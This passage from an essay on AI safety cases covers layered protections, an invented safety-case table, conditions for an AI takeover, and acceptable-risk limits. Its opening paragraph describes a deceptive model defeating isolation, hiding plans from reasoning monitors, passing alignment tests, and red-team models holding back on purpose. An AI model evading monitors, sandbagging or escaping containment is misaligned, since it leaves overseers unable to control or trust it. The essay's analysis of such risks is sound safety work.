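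Companies do try to vary their layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system controls once a model is in use. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated environment. This is a sensible test, but the layers may still fail for the same reason. A model that is deceptive and good at hacking could defeat the isolation, keep its plans out of the written reasoning that monitors read, and pass the alignment tests. The models that attack the environment could also hold back if they are deceptive too.

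### Putting the argument on paper

In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, developers often have to write a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

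A safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Here is an invented case for the claim that a model will do no serious harm outside the company during a training run:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | Engineers cut off the cluster, and strong models failed to break out | The new model is a better hacker than the ones that tried |
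| Monitors would notice an attempt | They caught 99% of the attempts that staff planted | The model's own attempts look different |
| Staff would stop the run in time | In drills, they shut it down within five minutes | The harm takes less than five minutes |

The main claim holds if the model can't get out, or if monitors notice and staff respond in time. If the isolation has a 5% chance of failing and the response a 10% chance, the chance that both fail is 0.5% when the failures are independent, but as much as 5% when every model able to break out can also fool the monitors. Laying out the argument this way lets a critic see that it depends on independence and ask for evidence that the failures are independent.

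To find out which claims a case needs, engineers can work backwards from the disaster. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, do this for a self-improving AI that seizes control. In their model, six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
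4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

A developer who showed that any one of these was false would rule out this kind of catastrophe, but not others, such as gradual disempowerment. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of them highly uncertain.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It offered guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By 18 November,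 OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. thezvi doubted the guidelines would be enough, but thought following them fully would be a huge improvement on existing practice.

OpenAI still writes the case and decides whether it is good enough, with oversight from its own foundation's board. Honest people in that position can fool themselves. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to authorise a system "are so often wrong", and he doesn't blame wickedness. Ord and colleagues recommend a second team to argue that the danger is real. For AI, this team would ideally work outside the company and see the same evidence.

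#### What a "low" rating rests on

Developers usually sum up their assessments in words. In its 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to "acceptable levels". In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report of this kind on Claude Opus 4. It rated the risk that sabotage by the model would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. The rating rested mainly on the judgements that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that it was poor at hiding complicated reasoning, and that the company's monitoring would catch much of what it might try.

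These are reasonable grounds, but each becomes weaker as models improve. "Very low" is also vague. One reader may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and only a disaster could show the rating to be wrong. A range with reasons, such as "between 0.01% and 1%, mostly because the monitoring may not work", would give critics something to dispute.

### How much risk is acceptable?

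A rating is useful only if there is a limit to compare it with. The limit for airliners is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, this allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Human extinction would be far worse than a plane crash, so the table shows what several limits would mean if the failure killed all eight billion people.

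| Limit | Expected deaths if each failure meant extinction |
|---|---|
| Airliner equipment: one failure per billion hours | 70,000 a year |
| A critical processor on urban trains: one per trillion hours | 70 a year |
| Ord and colleagues' illustration for the Geneva collider | 1,000 over its whole operation |
| The AI Futures Project's cap: 1% a month for each leading company | 80 million a month |

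The AI Futures Project's cap, though meant only for a dangerous period, is about 14,000 times as high as the airliner limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues the opposite, that people should take smaller probabilities seriously when the possible harm is greater. One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a tiny chance of disaster. The reply is that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues add that dropping a pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it, so such fanciful risks cancel out.

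No argument people know how to make about AI can meet the strictest limits. To keep expected deaths below 1,000, the chance of extinction would have to be below about one in eight million. If the safety argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of extinction given a flaw would have to be below one in 80,000, and showing that would require another argument at least as good. Safety at level 0.99 is a much looser standard, since it allows a 1% risk. The proof with a total risk of one in a thousand would meet it for a single decision, but ten such decisions would use up the whole 1%.

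A limit must also account for the risk of doing nothing. If waiting a year carried a 0.1% risk from other causes, a step that carried a 0.05% risk and ended those dangers would be worth taking, even though it broke the airliner limit. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that where engineers can't demonstrate the safety a rule requires, society can refuse the system or openly accept a weaker limit, at least at first. They regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, and one that nobody should disguise by claiming more than the technical evidence supports.
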